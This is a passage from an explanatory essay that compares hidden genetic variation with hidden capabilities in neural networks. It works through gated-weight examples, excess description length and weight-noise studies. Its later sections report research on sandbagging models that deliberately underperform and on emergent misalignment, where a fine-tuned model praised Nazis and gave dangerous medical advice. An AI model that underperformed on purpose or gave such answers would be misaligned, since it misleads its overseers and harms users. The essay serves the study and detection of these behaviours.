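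Researchers could run a more direct test in yeast by mixing strains that can form [PSI+] with otherwise identical strains that cannot, and letting them compete in changing environments with occasional sex. According to Griswold and Masel's calculations, the ability to form the prion should spread when adaptation requires changes in two genes and decline when one change is enough. Even if the ability spreads in this experiment, the prion could still be an accident of how Sup35 folds, with no selection maintaining it in the wild. Researchers would therefore also need to find out how often wild yeast needs changes in two genes to adapt.

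## What the comparison with trained neural networks requires

Andreas Wagner's model of a gene network computes each gene's next state from a weighted sum. Ng and Kinjo (2022) point out in *Computational Modelling of Plasticity-Led Evolution* that the model is mathematically equivalent to a recurrent neural network, which feeds its output back in as its next input.

Because of this match, the biology of hidden variation might seem to apply to artificial networks, such as the language models behind chatbots. Engineers train these networks by gradient descent. They measure the network's error as a number called the loss, calculate how the loss would change if each weight rose slightly (the gradient), and adjust each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. In fine-tuning, they train an already trained network further on a smaller, chosen set of data. Afterwards the network may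 show a capability that nobody had seen in it, or a new disposition, meaning a tendency to behave in a certain way across many situations.

In such cases, fine-tuning may elicit something the network already had, much as a shortage of Hsp90 can expose an old allele, or it may teach the network something new, which is closer to a new mutation. The shared equation can't show which of these happened, because it describes how a network runs, not how it acquired its weights.

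### What biologists have drawn from the shared equation

*How evolution learns to generalise* (Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues, 2017) used the link to study when evolution prepares organisms for new environments. The simulated organisms resemble insects with four features, such as antennae and front wings, which can each be present or absent. Eight combinations count as useful forms. The researchers selected for only three of these, switching from one target to the next at regular intervals. They then fixed the evolved connections, started the gene network from 5,000 random states and recorded which forms developed.

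| Conditions during evolution | Forms the network mostly produced |
|---|---|
| New target every 2 generations | One form, which matched none of the three targets |
| New target every 4 million generations | The first target only |
| New target every 40,000 generations | All three targets and, less often, three other forms from the class |
| New target every 20,000 generations, with a cost that favours few connections | All eight forms in the class |

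Kouvaris and colleagues compare strong canalization of past targets to over-fitting, in which a network memorizes its training examples and handles new ones badly. A penalty that favours few connections helped more than random noise in the targets or a penalty that favours weak connections.

Later work on very large networks complicates this comparison. Frank (2026), in *Generalization as the great leap in evolvability*, explains that networks with far more weights than they need to fit their training data often handle new inputs better than smaller networks. Many different weight settings fit the same data equally well. Frank suggests that different gene networks can likewise produce the same phenotype in every environment encountered so far, but different phenotypes in a new one.

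That is close to a description of cryptic variation, but cryptic variation requires several networks that differ from one another. The simulation by Kouvaris and colleagues has only one, an average genotype that represents the whole population, and each mutation either replaces it or disappears. The simulation can show how a network comes to generalize, but it has no individuals among which hidden differences could build up.

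Ng and Kinjo find no analogy for cryptic genetic variation in machine learning. They reason that "neutral" weights, which do not improve performance, tend to be eliminated to make models simpler and more robust. This is a weak argument because engineers can leave such weights in place, and the large networks Frank describes have many more weights than they need. There are stronger reasons to doubt the analogy.

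### One network and a population

Losing a buffer such as Hsp90 reveals differences between individuals. A trained model is a single set of weights, so damaging it may change its behaviour but cannot reveal such differences. The equivalent of comparing two genotypes with and without working Hsp90 is to test two networks, one with the suspected structure and one without it, before and after fine-tuning. Researchers could also train many networks from different random starting weights and treat them as a population.

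Ordinary training also has no counterpart to recombination, because a single network has nothing to recombine with. Recombination brought scattered alleles together in Waddington's lines, and it produces complex adaptations in the model by Trotter and colleagues.

The third difference is that mutations arise whether or not they help, and selection then acts on the results, while gradient descent calculates which changes would help and makes them directly. Ng and Kinjo compare this to Lamarckian evolution, in which offspring inherit improvements their parents acquired. Gradient descent changes any weight that affects the loss, unless the effects on different training examples cancel out, so an unwanted structure that influences the output during training is unlikely to survive unchanged.

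A better biological counterpart may be a developmental programme that every member of a species carries but does not use. *Developmental bias as a cause and consequence of adaptive radiation and divergence* describes several species of *Pheidole* ants that produced a "supersoldier" caste when researchers induced it in the laboratory. This suggests that the ants had kept the programme for 45 to 60 million years without using it. A single genome contains the programme, as a single network would contain a hidden capability, and the programme can exist without differences between individuals.

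Ng and Kinjo draw a related distinction between an organism's response to a new environment and the hidden mutations that the response uncovers. A network that gives an unusual answer to an unusual prompt may simply be responding to its environment.

### Picbreeder's images

The most detailed study of canalization in artificial networks looks at Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images. Each image came from a small network that takes a pixel's position and returns its colour. Visitors picked the images they liked, and the software mutated the networks that produced them, sometimes after combining two or more.

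In *The Emergence of Canalization and Evolvability in an Open-Ended, Interactive Evolutionary System*, Huizinga, Stanley and Clune (2017) examined 13 of these networks by hand. They varied the weight of one connection at a time, usually from −3 to 3 in steps of 0.1, and labelled what changed in the image. In a picture called "Spotlight Casting Shadow", some connections changed only the object, only its shadow or only the spotlight. Others resized the object and its shadow together. The researchers call this canalization because mutations tend to change the image in a few coherent ways and seldom in others. But in a picture of a dolphin, most connections affected everything at once.

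The researchers acknowledge that the labels were subjective. For one network, they also paid online workers who did not know the hypothesis to do the labeling, and the workers' labels were similar.

The 9,585 networks measured automatically were, on average, slightly more modular (their connections fell more into separate groups) and slightly more hierarchical than random networks grown from the same parents. Networks with more of either property tended to have more published descendants, but the correlations were only 0.026 and 0.037, so each property accounts for less than 0.2 percent of the variation in the number of descendants.

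Some structures lasted for many generations. One connection controlled the keyhole in a picture of a doorknob. It controlled the size of the object in "Spotlight Casting Shadow", a descendant 61 generations later, and the size and shape of a standing man after another 35 generations. A group of connections that drew a simple face also survived in many lineages whose final images looked very different.

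Picbreeder has no mutation that deletes a connection, so the survival of these connections is less surprising than the similarity of their roles. The structures also affected the images that visitors saw, so visitors could select for them. The study is therefore evidence that useful structures persist, but it doesn't show that hidden ones do.

### Identical images from different networks

Gradient descent can reproduce an image with a very different network from the one that first generated it. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) trained a network to copy a skull bred on Picbreeder, using the same architecture but new random weights. The two skulls look identical, but the networks respond differently when their weights are changed. Changing a single weight in the bred network can open the mouth or make the skull wink, whereas changing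 a weight in the trained network distorts the whole picture. Two genotypes with the same phenotype can likewise respond differently to mutation. Comparing the finished images would not reveal this difference between the networks.

The difference also affects fine-tuning. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, fine-tuned both kinds of network on one region of an image, for example to open the skull's mouth and then close it. After each of 30 rounds, they measured the damage to the rest of the image. The damage was smaller in the bred networks on four such tasks, but not when the task was to paint an arbitrary X on one side of the skull.

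Lehman and Stanley then added spare units to the bred networks, with outgoing weights so close to zero that the images stayed the same. The more units they added, the more damage fine-tuning did. They think fine-tuning built new features out of the spare units. If so, part of a network can have almost no effect on the output before fine-tuning and matter afterwards, without having stored anything useful.

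### A weight that training cannot reach

Even so, a useful structure can stay hidden through training. Consider a network that turns an input x into the output

y = w₁x + g·w₂x,

where g is a gate that multiplies the second term. If t is the desired output and the loss is half the squared error, (y − t)²/2, the gradients are:

| Quantity | Gradient | Gradient when g = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| w₁ | (y − t)x | (y − t)x |
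| w₂ | (y − t)gx | 0 |
| g | (y − t)w₂x | (y − t)w₂x |

Suppose that x = 1, t = 2, w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 5, and that engineers hold g at 0. The output is 1, so the error is −1. If each step subtracts a tenth of the gradient, w₁ rises to 1.1 after one step and to about 1.995 after 50, while the hidden weight w₂ stays at exactly 5. Once w₁ has reached 2, a small change in another weight, raising g from 0 to 0.1, brings back the effect of w₂ and takes the output from 2 to 2.5.

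A trainable gate stays shut only while its gradient is zero. In the example, the gradient on g is always w₂ times the gradient on w₁, so both are zero once w₁ fits the data. If engineers let training change g from the start, its first gradient is −5, so one step raises it to 0.5. In *ReZero is All You Need*, Bachlechner, Majumder and colleagues (2020) use this behaviour to train very deep networks by setting a similar gate to zero in every layer. The gates open as training begins.

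Suppose engineers fine-tune the finished network towards an output of 2.5. All three quantities can change, and each step subtracts a hundredth of the gradient. The table compares this network with one whose hidden weight is zero.

| | Hidden weight 5 | Hidden weight 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Output before fine-tuning | 2 | 2 |
| w₁ after one step | 2.005 | 2.005 |
| g after one step | 0.025 | 0 |
| Output after one step | 2.13 | 2.005 |

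The first network closes 26 percent of the gap in one step, and the second closes 1 percent. This difference in learning speed shows which network had the hidden weight, at least when the networks are otherwise identical. The final output does not show this because both networks eventually reach 2.5.

Weight decay would gradually erase the hidden weight, because it shrinks every weight by a fixed fraction at each step. This common technique works much like the penalty on strong connections in the simulations by Kouvaris and colleagues. When g is 0, the loss does not restore w₂. If decay removes 0.1 percent per step, w₂ falls from 5 to 1.84 after 1,000 steps and to 0.03 after 5,000. Ng and Kinjo's point about neutral weights therefore holds here if training lasts long enough.

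A structure that the network uses occasionally can withstand decay. Suppose the gate opens fully for 1 percent of the training examples, the best value of w₂ for those examples is 5, and w₁ stays fixed. With the original step size of a tenth, those examples pull w₂ towards 5 as strongly as decay pulls it towards 0, so it settles at about 2.5. A capability could therefore persist in a large model because it helps with a rare part of the training data, even if ordinary use never reveals it.

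The gate resembles a buffer but not a capacitor, because it can preserve something old but no new variation builds up behind it. *Compensatory evolution and the origins of innovations* (2012) describes how genes with weakened effects accumulate new variation. While the gate is closed, however, w₂ either stays the same or shrinks.

### Four tests for hidden structure

The biological experiments suggest four tests for a claim that fine-tuning brought out something a network already had.

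1. The structure was there beforehand. Marzec and colleagues used crosses and DNA sequences to show that most of the response to heat shock came from old alleles. With networks this should be easier, because researchers can keep an exact copy of the weights from before fine-tuning and look for the structure there. As a control, they can train a similar network without the data that might have produced the structure, much as Bateman repeated Waddington's selection in a nearly uniform strain.
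2. It had no measurable effect in ordinary use. This depends on how many cases researchers examine and what they count as ordinary. If a network shows a behaviour in 1 of every 1,000 answers, a test with 300 prompts has a 74 percent chance of missing it. The behaviour would then be rare, not hidden.
3. An identifiable mechanism hid it. The small-eye allele in flour beetles may have gone unnoticed because it was rare and recessive, whatever Hsp90 was doing. In the gated network, opening the gate reveals the effect of w₂ and closing it hides the effect again, with no further training. Random changes of the same size make a useful control, since removing almost any gene from Bergman and Siegal's simulated networks revealed variation.
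4. The perturbation did not itself supply the trait. Heat shock and a severe loss of Hsp90 can both cause new mutations. Fine-tuning is a harder case because its data often contain examples of the very trait in question. Researchers can fine-tune a network that lacks the structure on the same data and see whether it acquires the trait as quickly. They can also use data that have nothing to do with the trait.

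The fourth test applies to Lehman and Stanley's results because their first targets came from changing single weights in the bred networks. Those networks might have had an advantage because one weight could produce the target. In the mouth task, however, the weight that produced the target was not among those that moved most during fine-tuning. The bred skull network was also damaged less with two targets made in image-editing software, a smaller nose and a different open mouth, although not every target the researchers tried worked equally well.

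### Persistence after the perturbation ends

Genetic assimilation also requires the trait to remain after its trigger is gone. Fine-tuning changes the weights themselves, so a trait that is still there when fine-tuning stops has not yet passed a test comparable to Waddington's. Researchers would have to reverse the change that revealed the trait or resume ordinary training. In the gated example, they could set g back to 0. The trait still depended on the gate if the output returns to 2, but not if w₁ has meanwhile risen to 2.5 and keeps the trait in place.

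A prompt is a closer counterpart of heat shock, because it changes a network's behaviour without changing its weights. *An evolutionary perspective on modes of learning in Transformers* (2025) compares genetic assimilation to a shift that can occur during the training of transformers, the networks behind most language models. They first rely on information in the prompt and later on information stored in their weights. Researchers could test for a similar shift by finding a behaviour that needs a particular prompt, training the network further, and checking whether the behaviour still appears without the prompt.

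The persistence of a trait does not show where it came from. A network can retain a newly taught skill just as well as an old one. Similarly, Bateman's flies kept their dumpy wings without heat even though the main allele was probably new.

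## Tests for hidden capabilities in language models

The four tests determine whether a structure existed before fine-tuning, whether it had no measurable effect in ordinary use, what hid it, and whether fine-tuning supplied it. They are easiest to apply to small networks whose contents researchers choose in advance. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) used two kinds of these networks in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*. They made the first kind by writing a program, such as one that counts a certain letter in a string, and using a tool called Tracr to convert it directly into the weights of a transformer. They trained the second kind on counting and indexing tasks, using strings generated by an artificial grammar.

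### Old capabilities under a wrapper

Jain and colleagues took networks that could count one letter and fine-tuned them to count another. In some of the fine-tuning data, the two counts always differed by the same amount. Suppose every string has two more b's than a's. A network that counts a's can report the right number of b's by adding 2. It correctly answers 5 for a string with three a's and five b's, but it also answers 5 for a string with three a's and four b's, which shows that it still counts a's.

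The researchers call the small added step a wrapper. Wrappers usually involved only a few weights or neurons, and removing these brought back the original behaviour. A linear readout of the network's internal activity could also recover the answers the original network would have given. Retraining the networks on some of the original data restored the old capability after a few training steps. The researchers found similar results in language models trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories.

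Recovering a capability by removing weights is stronger evidence that it was hidden than recovering it by retraining, because retraining adds examples of the task. The speed of retraining therefore means little without a comparison network that never had the capability. Together, the results show that fine-tuning can hide a capability without destroying it. But these capabilities were known before fine-tuning, whereas the usual question with large language models is whether fine-tuning brings out a capability that nobody had seen.

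### Training a few parameters

One approach is to limit how much a model can learn from fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning may change billions of a network's parameters, which are its adjustable numbers, mostly weights. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, reports the results of training only a few randomly chosen parameters. The study measures the gap in scores between a pretrained model and the same model after full fine-tuning. If a model scores 20 percent before full fine-tuning and 80 percent after, closing half the gap means reaching 50 percent.

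Training 10 to 100 parameters closed as much as half the gap, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95 percent of it. The relationship followed an S-shaped (logistic) curve across several task formats, subject areas, model sizes and model families, including models that reason step by step before they answer. *Neural Thickets* (Gan and Isola, 2026) cites a similar result from Morris and colleagues, who trained a model on mathematical reasoning by changing only 13 parameters.

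The number of trained parameters limits how much information fine-tuning can add. At 16 bits each, 100 parameters hold at most 1,600 bits, or 200 bytes, about two lines of text. That is too little to spell out how to solve a wide range of problems, so the frozen weights must supply most of the ability. Ten thousand parameters can hold 20,000 bytes, or about 3,000 words, so fine-tuning could have taught the model much more in the result for 95 percent of the gap.

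The argument is about quantity and does not show what the frozen weights contained. They might hold the whole skill, or only general abilities that a small change can combine into that skill. Part of the gap may also have little to do with skill. If a model already solves the problems but writes its answers in the wrong format, changing a few parameters could correct the format and raise the score sharply.

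### Excess description length

*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) measures the information that a model absorbs from its fine-tuning data. The calculation starts from the model's loss on each answer, in bits. If the model gives the right answer a probability of 1/8, the loss is 3 bits, because 2³ = 8. The loss falls to 0 when that probability is 1.

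To calculate the excess description length (EDL), researchers record the loss on each training example just before the model trains on it, and add up these losses. After training, they measure the average loss on new examples, multiply it by the number of training examples, and subtract the result:

EDL = Σᵢ ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) − n·L_test(θ*)

Here xᵢ and yᵢ are the question and answer in example i, n is the number of examples, ℓ is the loss, and θᵢ₋₁ are the weights just before the model trains on example i. The final weights are θ*, and L_test is the average loss on new examples. The first term is the total loss on the answers while the model is still learning. The second is the total loss the final model would have, on average, on n new examples.

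One of the paper's toy calculations illustrates elicitation. A model assigns equal probability to eight possible rules for a task, each of which gives a different answer. The first example's answer takes 3 bits to encode and identifies the right rule. Later answers take no bits, so the EDL is 3 bits however many examples follow.

Another toy calculation represents teaching. The model has to learn K separate facts, and each example shows one of them at random. If an unknown fact costs Δ bits more than a known one, the expected EDL is about

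KΔ[1 − (1 + n/K)e^(−n/K)].

The table compares the two cases. The second has 100 facts, and each question has eight equally likely answers, so Δ is 3 bits.

| Examples | Elicited: total EDL | Elicited: EDL per example | Taught: total EDL | Taught: EDL per example | Taught: loss on new questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 bits | 0.30 | 1.4 bits | 0.14 | 2.7 |
| 50 | 3 bits | 0.06 | 27 bits | 0.54 | 1.8 |
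| 200 | 3 bits | 0.015 | 178 bits | 0.89 | 0.4 |
| 1,000 | 3 bits | 0.003 | 300 bits | 0.30 | 0.0 |

EDL per example falls from the start in the elicited case, but in the taught case it rises until about 180 examples and then falls. After ten examples the taught model has the lower total EDL, but only because it has learned so little. A low EDL therefore suggests elicitation only if the model's performance has also improved a lot.

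Donoway and colleagues prove that the expected EDL can't be negative as long as no training step makes the model worse, on average, at predicting new examples. They also prove that it is zero if the answers are random and the model starts by treating them all as equally likely, since nothing it learns will help with new questions. Their third result is that, with enough data, EDL per example approaches an older measure that compares the model during training with the best possible model instead of the fully trained one.

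A falling curve does not prove that the model already had the capability. Suppose researchers invent a country and teach a model which of eight colours its flag has. The model cannot have known the answer, yet learning it takes 3 bits and produces exactly the elicited pattern in the table. EDL measures how much a model had to learn, so it can be low even when the capability is new.

Learning the required answer format can also distort the curve, so Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer itself. The EDL also depends on the training method, so comparisons need to use the same one. For example, a lower learning rate can raise the EDL by slowing improvement, even if the final model is equally good.

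*Bits That Count* applies the measure to several families of language models on tasks including arithmetic, reading comprehension and science questions. When the models already had the capability, fine-tuning needed orders of magnitude less information to reach comparable performance. In many cases, a few bits from a single example were enough to reach a large part of the maximum performance. These results support the toy calculations, but to check the measure, researchers also need a separate way of knowing what each model had already learned, which they can get from experiments that control its earlier training.

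### Adding random noise to the weights

Fine-tuning data usually contain examples of the capability in question, which makes the fourth test hard to pass, but random noise contains no such examples. Gan and Isola made many copies of each of several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 language models, which ranged from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. They added noise by shifting every weight in each copy by a small random amount, then tested the copies without training them.

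They define solution density as the probability that a noisy copy beats the original by at least a margin m:

δ(m) = P[s(θ + ε) ≥ s(θ) + m]

Here θ is the original weights, s is the score on a task, and ε is noise drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.005. If the original model scores 60 percent and 80 of 1,000 copies score at least 65 percent, the density for a margin of 5 percentage points is 0.08.

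Density rose with model size. On GSM8K, which consists of grade-school mathematics problems, no noisy copy of the smallest model did as well as the original, while 64 percent of the copies of the largest model matched or beat their original. On Countdown, in which a model must combine given numbers to reach a target, the share rose from 8 percent for the smallest model to 60 percent for the largest.

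Much of this rise may only mean that larger models tolerate noise better. If noise changed which questions a model got right without changing its ability, about half the copies would match or beat the original by chance. The largest model's shares are not far above half. The results for positive margins are better evidence, and the density for a gain of 5 points also increased with model size.

If a copy scores well by luck, its advantage should disappear when researchers test it on new questions. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) reports such a test with 18 models. For each model, the researchers made 300 noisy copies, kept the 20 that did best on one set of GSM8K questions, and tested those on another set. In 12 of the 18 models, some of the selected copies still improved, so some improvements are real. On average, though, only a fifth of the selected copies improved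 again.

Gan and Isola also found that the improved copies were specialists. They ranked 500 noisy copies on seven tasks in mathematics, programming, writing and chemistry, and measured disagreement between the rankings as 1 minus the average correlation between tasks. This is 0 if the same copies do best at everything and 1 if the rankings are unrelated. Disagreement rose with model size, and copies that improved most on one task often did worse on others.

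Chance could also produce some of this pattern. If the copies of a large model are almost equally able, chance largely determines their ranks, and ranks on different tasks will be nearly unrelated. Researchers could check by testing each copy twice on different questions from the same task, since copies that really specialize in that task should keep their rank.

### Formatting, selection and voting

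Gan and Isola used the noisy copies in place of fine-tuning. They typically made 5,000 copies, chose the 50 that did best on 200 training questions, and took a vote among those copies' answers to each test question. The table compares the result with the original model's score, both on a single try and with a vote among several of its answers. OLMo is a family of models with published training data.

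| Model and task | Original | Original with voting | Noisy copies with voting | Noisy copies ÷ original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, GSM8K | 39.9% | 41.0% | 54.1% | 1.4 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, GSM8K | 79.8% | 82.5% | 87.1% | 1.1 |
| OLMo 3 7B base model, GSM8K | 78.5% | 79.5% | 85.0% | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, Countdown | 10.0% | 12.8% | 58.4% | 5.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Countdown | 10.8% | 25.6% | 63.6% | 5.9 |

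To find out how much of the gain came from formatting, Gan and Isola examined the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's answers to 1,319 GSM8K questions. A strict checker rejected any final answer that did not follow the marker required by the instructions. The noisy copies got 86.7 percent of the questions right. This included 19.0 percent of all questions where the original model had found the right number but written it in the wrong form, and another 12.3 percent where it had the wrong number. About three fifths of the newly accepted answers therefore corrected the format.

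These figures imply that the original model scored about 56 percent with the strict checker, well below the 79.8 percent in the table, which presumably reflects more lenient marking. A reported gain from noise can therefore depend heavily on how researchers mark the answers. The part of the gain that came from formatting also fails the second test for a hidden capability, since anyone who read the original answers could see that the model had solved the problems. The much larger gains on Countdown need a similar breakdown before they count as hidden mathematical skill.

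*Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) questions whether adding noise to the weights reveals anything hidden in them. The study reproduced the gains, then left every weight unchanged and added a random bias to the model's logits, the scores it gives to possible next words or parts of words. On most reasoning tasks, this worked at least as well as adding noise to all the weights. A mathematical analysis also suggested that small changes to the weights act mainly by shifting the logits. The gains could therefore come from producing varied answers, selecting the perturbations that give the best ones and voting, even if no expert models are hidden near the original.

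Good copies may also be harder to find than their density suggests. In *Auditing Neural Thickets with Low-Rank Routes*, Lžičař compared a broad search for noisy copies of a Qwen2.5 model with searches restricted to a few directions. On Countdown, the restricted searches did better in two of four comparisons and worse in the other two. Results looked stronger when Lžičař used the test answers to pick the best copy, which nobody can do in practice.

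### Stored variation or new mutations

Gan and Isola describe a pretrained model as a distribution of models that already contains task experts. They made the copies they tested by adding noise to the model, and they used the same kind of noise whatever the task. Each copy is therefore closer to an organism with new mutations than to one with stored variation. Choosing the best copies is selection among new mutants, and a high solution density means many possible mutations are useful.

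Whether those mutations help depends on what the model learned earlier. When Gan and Isola applied the same method to networks without pretraining, performance stayed near zero at every size. Pretraining therefore acts like a potentiator, as Hsp90 did in yeast, where mutations in *ERG3* protected against fluconazole only when Hsp90 was working. Gan and Isola themselves draw a parallel with the Baldwin effect, in which evolution favours organisms that can quickly learn what they need during their lives.

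New mutations can still expose an existing capability, as would happen if random noise opened the gate in the gated example and revealed the hidden weight. The small amount of information in the selection step makes this plausible. Picking the best of 5,000 copies supplies at most 12.3 bits about the task (2^12.3 is about 5,000), and picking the best 50 supplies about 400. That is too little to describe general arithmetic from scratch, but it may be enough to choose an answer format or a better way of using skills the model already has.

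The noise experiments are therefore good evidence that fine-tuning could draw on existing skills, but they do not show that those skills were hidden. To show that, researchers would have to find the structure that a successful copy uses, confirm that it was inactive in the original, and switch it on without adding the rest of the noise.

### Models made to underperform

In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) compared ordinary models with versions already known to score below their real ability. They added noise of increasing strength to the weights in five separate runs, and divided the best score by the score without noise. A ratio of 1 means that noise never improved the score.

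| Model | Test | Ordinary version | Underperforming version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Grade-school mathematics | 1.14 | 1.80 |
| Mistral 7B | Grade-school mathematics | 1.00 | 1.86 |
| Phi-3-mini | General knowledge | 1.00 | 1.27 |
| Phi-3-medium | School science | 1.03 | 10.29 |

Noise raised the underperforming version's score in all 17 model-benchmark pairs that the paper counts (its results table lists 18). The ratios for the underperforming versions ranged from 1.18 to 10.29, while no ordinary version's ratio exceeded 1.14.

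The ratios exaggerate the contrast in two ways. An ordinary model that already scores 80 percent can't have a ratio above 1.25. And a model that scores below chance on a multiple-choice test can improve just by answering more randomly. Phi-3-medium must have scored under 10 percent before its tenfold rise, and guessing among four options gives about 25 percent, so some of that rise could have come from noise that scrambled the model's answers.

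Scrambling cannot explain the gains in mathematics, because the model has to write out a number and a random one is almost never right. In another test, the underperforming version of a much larger model, Mistral Large, solved 66.6 percent of 30 problems without noise. Two versions with added noise solved all 30, matching the model's normal performance.

This result passes the first test because the ordinary version demonstrated the capability, and the fourth because noise contains no mathematics. It is also the closest match so far to the experiments that impair Hsp90, since untargeted damage seems to have disabled something masking an ability. But the researchers had set up the masking themselves. No new variation had built up behind it, so it was at most a buffer and not a capacitor. The experiment also doesn't show how often such masking occurs when nobody has arranged it.

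### Whether the two noise results conflict

Tice and colleagues assumed that noise should almost never substantially improve a model already performing at full capability, whereas Gan and Isola report large improvements in ordinary models. On grade-school mathematics, however, their results are similar. Gan and Isola raised the score of the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model by a factor of 1.1, which is within the range that Tice and colleagues found for ordinary models. The smallest Qwen model gained more, but that result combined the votes of 50 copies chosen from 5,000.

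The exception is Countdown, where an ordinary Llama model improved almost sixfold, more than nearly all the underperforming models in the other study. Gan and Isola considered whether their models might have been underperforming too, but rejected this mainly because the OLMo base model also improved, and its published training data and methods show no deliberate suppression. A large improvement after adding noise therefore does not by itself show that something was suppressing a model's ability. The original model may have answered in the wrong format, or the search may have been large enough to find a rare improvement.

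The share of noise samples that help may be more informative than how much the best one helps. In the underperforming models, 61 to 100 percent of single runs with noise, depending on the model, produced a higher ratio than any run with the ordinary version. In *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, only about a fifth of the 20 copies selected as the best of 300 still improved on new questions. If almost any disturbance restores an ability, a fragile mechanism was probably masking it, whereas chance discovery is more likely if only a few disturbances help. To compare the two cases directly, researchers could give both kinds of model the same tasks and the same number of noise samples, and score each copy individually, without voting.

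### Models trained with and without the relevant material

The closest equivalent of Bateman's nearly uniform strain is a language model trained without the relevant material. Researchers can train two versions of a model, identical except that only one sees this material, then fine-tune both in the same way.

In one such experiment, Donoway and colleagues first taught a model a skill such as multiplication, written with an operator symbol, and then measured how much information it needed to learn a related task. The earlier training reduced that amount by a factor of 10 to 100 and changed the shape of the curve from the one typical of teaching to the one typical of elicitation. This is the best evidence that EDL depends on what a model has already learned, because the researchers controlled that learning.

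The model without the lesson could still learn the task, whereas Bateman's flies did not respond to selection at all. This is expected, because fine-tuning data can teach a missing skill, while heat shock rarely produces a missing allele. The test for networks therefore compares how quickly each version learns, as in the gated example. The experiment is also clearer evidence of transfer between tasks than of a hidden skill, since anyone who used the operator symbol could have seen that the model could multiply.

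Gan and Isola ran a simpler version with small networks that predict the next point on a curve. The first network had no pretraining, the second had trained on a mixture of straight lines, waves and other shapes, and the third had trained only on straight lines. The researchers then made 1,000 noisy copies of each network and looked for copies that could continue a particular straight line.

| Pretraining | Original network | Noisy copies |
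|---|---|---|
| None | Failed | No good continuations |
| Mixture of shapes | Unreliable | Some continued the line well |
| Straight lines only | Almost perfect | No room for improvement |

The training mixture included straight lines, so the useful copies may have used something the network had learned about them. They may instead have used a general ability to continue smooth curves. Training another network on the same mixture without straight lines would distinguish these possibilities. If noisy copies of that network continued the line equally well, the ability would not depend on earlier experience with lines.

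For a full-sized language model, researchers would have to filter the relevant text out of the pretraining data. They would train one model on all the text, another on the filtered text, and a third on text with the same amount of unrelated material removed. The third model would let them check whether any difference between the first two comes from the subject of the missing text or only from having less training text. The invented results below show how many fine-tuning examples the first two might need to reach the same score.

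| All text | Filtered text | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | The relevant text had supplied most of the capability |
| 10 | 10 | General abilities and the fine-tuning examples were enough |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | The relevant text had given little usable preparation |

Only the first result would be evidence that researchers had elicited something the model learned from that text. Even then, they would have to check that the model trained on all the text did not already show the capability in ordinary use.

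Filters also miss some relevant documents. One that removes 99 percent of a million leaves 10,000, which may be enough to learn from. The inbred fly line D907 posed a similar problem, because it still carried the variation that let it assimilate extra wing veins. An imperfect filter makes the two models more alike, so a small difference between them would be weak evidence that the removed text did not matter. Researchers can reduce this uncertainty by varying the amount of relevant text. Jain and colleagues could do this with their artificial grammar, which let them set how often each counting task appeared in pretraining. If the capability comes from the relevant text, models that have seen more of it should need fewer fine-tuning examples.

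## Tests for hidden dispositions in language models

Hidden dispositions are harder to test for than hidden capabilities. A model that can't multiply will almost never produce the right product by accident, so correct answers are good evidence of the skill. But most language models can write a villain's speech if a user asks for one, so a test for a disposition to behave badly has to measure whether the model tends to do so when nobody has asked it to. Examples of bad behaviour in the fine-tuning data could create that tendency, so the fourth test, that the perturbation did not itself supply the trait, is especially hard to pass.

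### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's model GPT-4o to write computer code with security flaws. Afterwards it also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. It praised Nazis, for example, and gave dangerous medical advice. Betley's group called this emergent misalignment. A model is misaligned if its behaviour conflicts with what its developers intended.

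Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) report in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that the data consisted of 6,000 requests for Python code, each with an insecure answer. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) report in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that 20 percent of the model's answers were misaligned on eight questions that Betley's group picked because they showed interesting behaviour. The figure was 6 percent on 48 questions that the group had fixed in advance. The lower figure is more reliable, because picking questions by their results inflates the rate.

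*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the two control datasets. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that users asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Neither dataset made models broadly misaligned in the original tests, so neither training on code nor the insecure code itself is enough to explain the effect. The harmful dataset differs in that the assistant puts users at risk without warning them.

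The result fits both accounts of fine-tuning. On the elicitation account, a model picks up harmful tendencies from its pretraining text, later training suppresses them, and fine-tuning on the insecure code releases them. On the teaching account, fine-tuning on the insecure code creates a new tendency that is easy to learn. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes an argument that general misalignment is a more stable solution than a narrow bad habit and gives a lower loss. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) credits Soligo and colleagues with showing that the broad solution is easier for a model. This may be because a narrow habit requires both the bad behaviour and a rule that confines it to code, while a broad habit requires only the behaviour.

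### Replications and failures

Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o but had less success with 12 open models, whose weights anyone can download. They fine-tuned each model twice on insecure code and twice on secure code. Only two models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became clearly more misaligned in both insecure-code runs, and three others did in one.

Models that started out better aligned deteriorated more (correlation −0.60). Schreiber and Goldstein see this as a sign that fine-tuning erodes existing alignment, which would fit elicitation. But the correlation could also arise because models with higher initial scores have more room to drop.

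Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, tested eight open models on 13 harmful datasets, 12 of which had a harmless version with the same prompts. They measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and discrimination, and left out test questions on the same subject as the fine-tuning data. Their measure of susceptibility is

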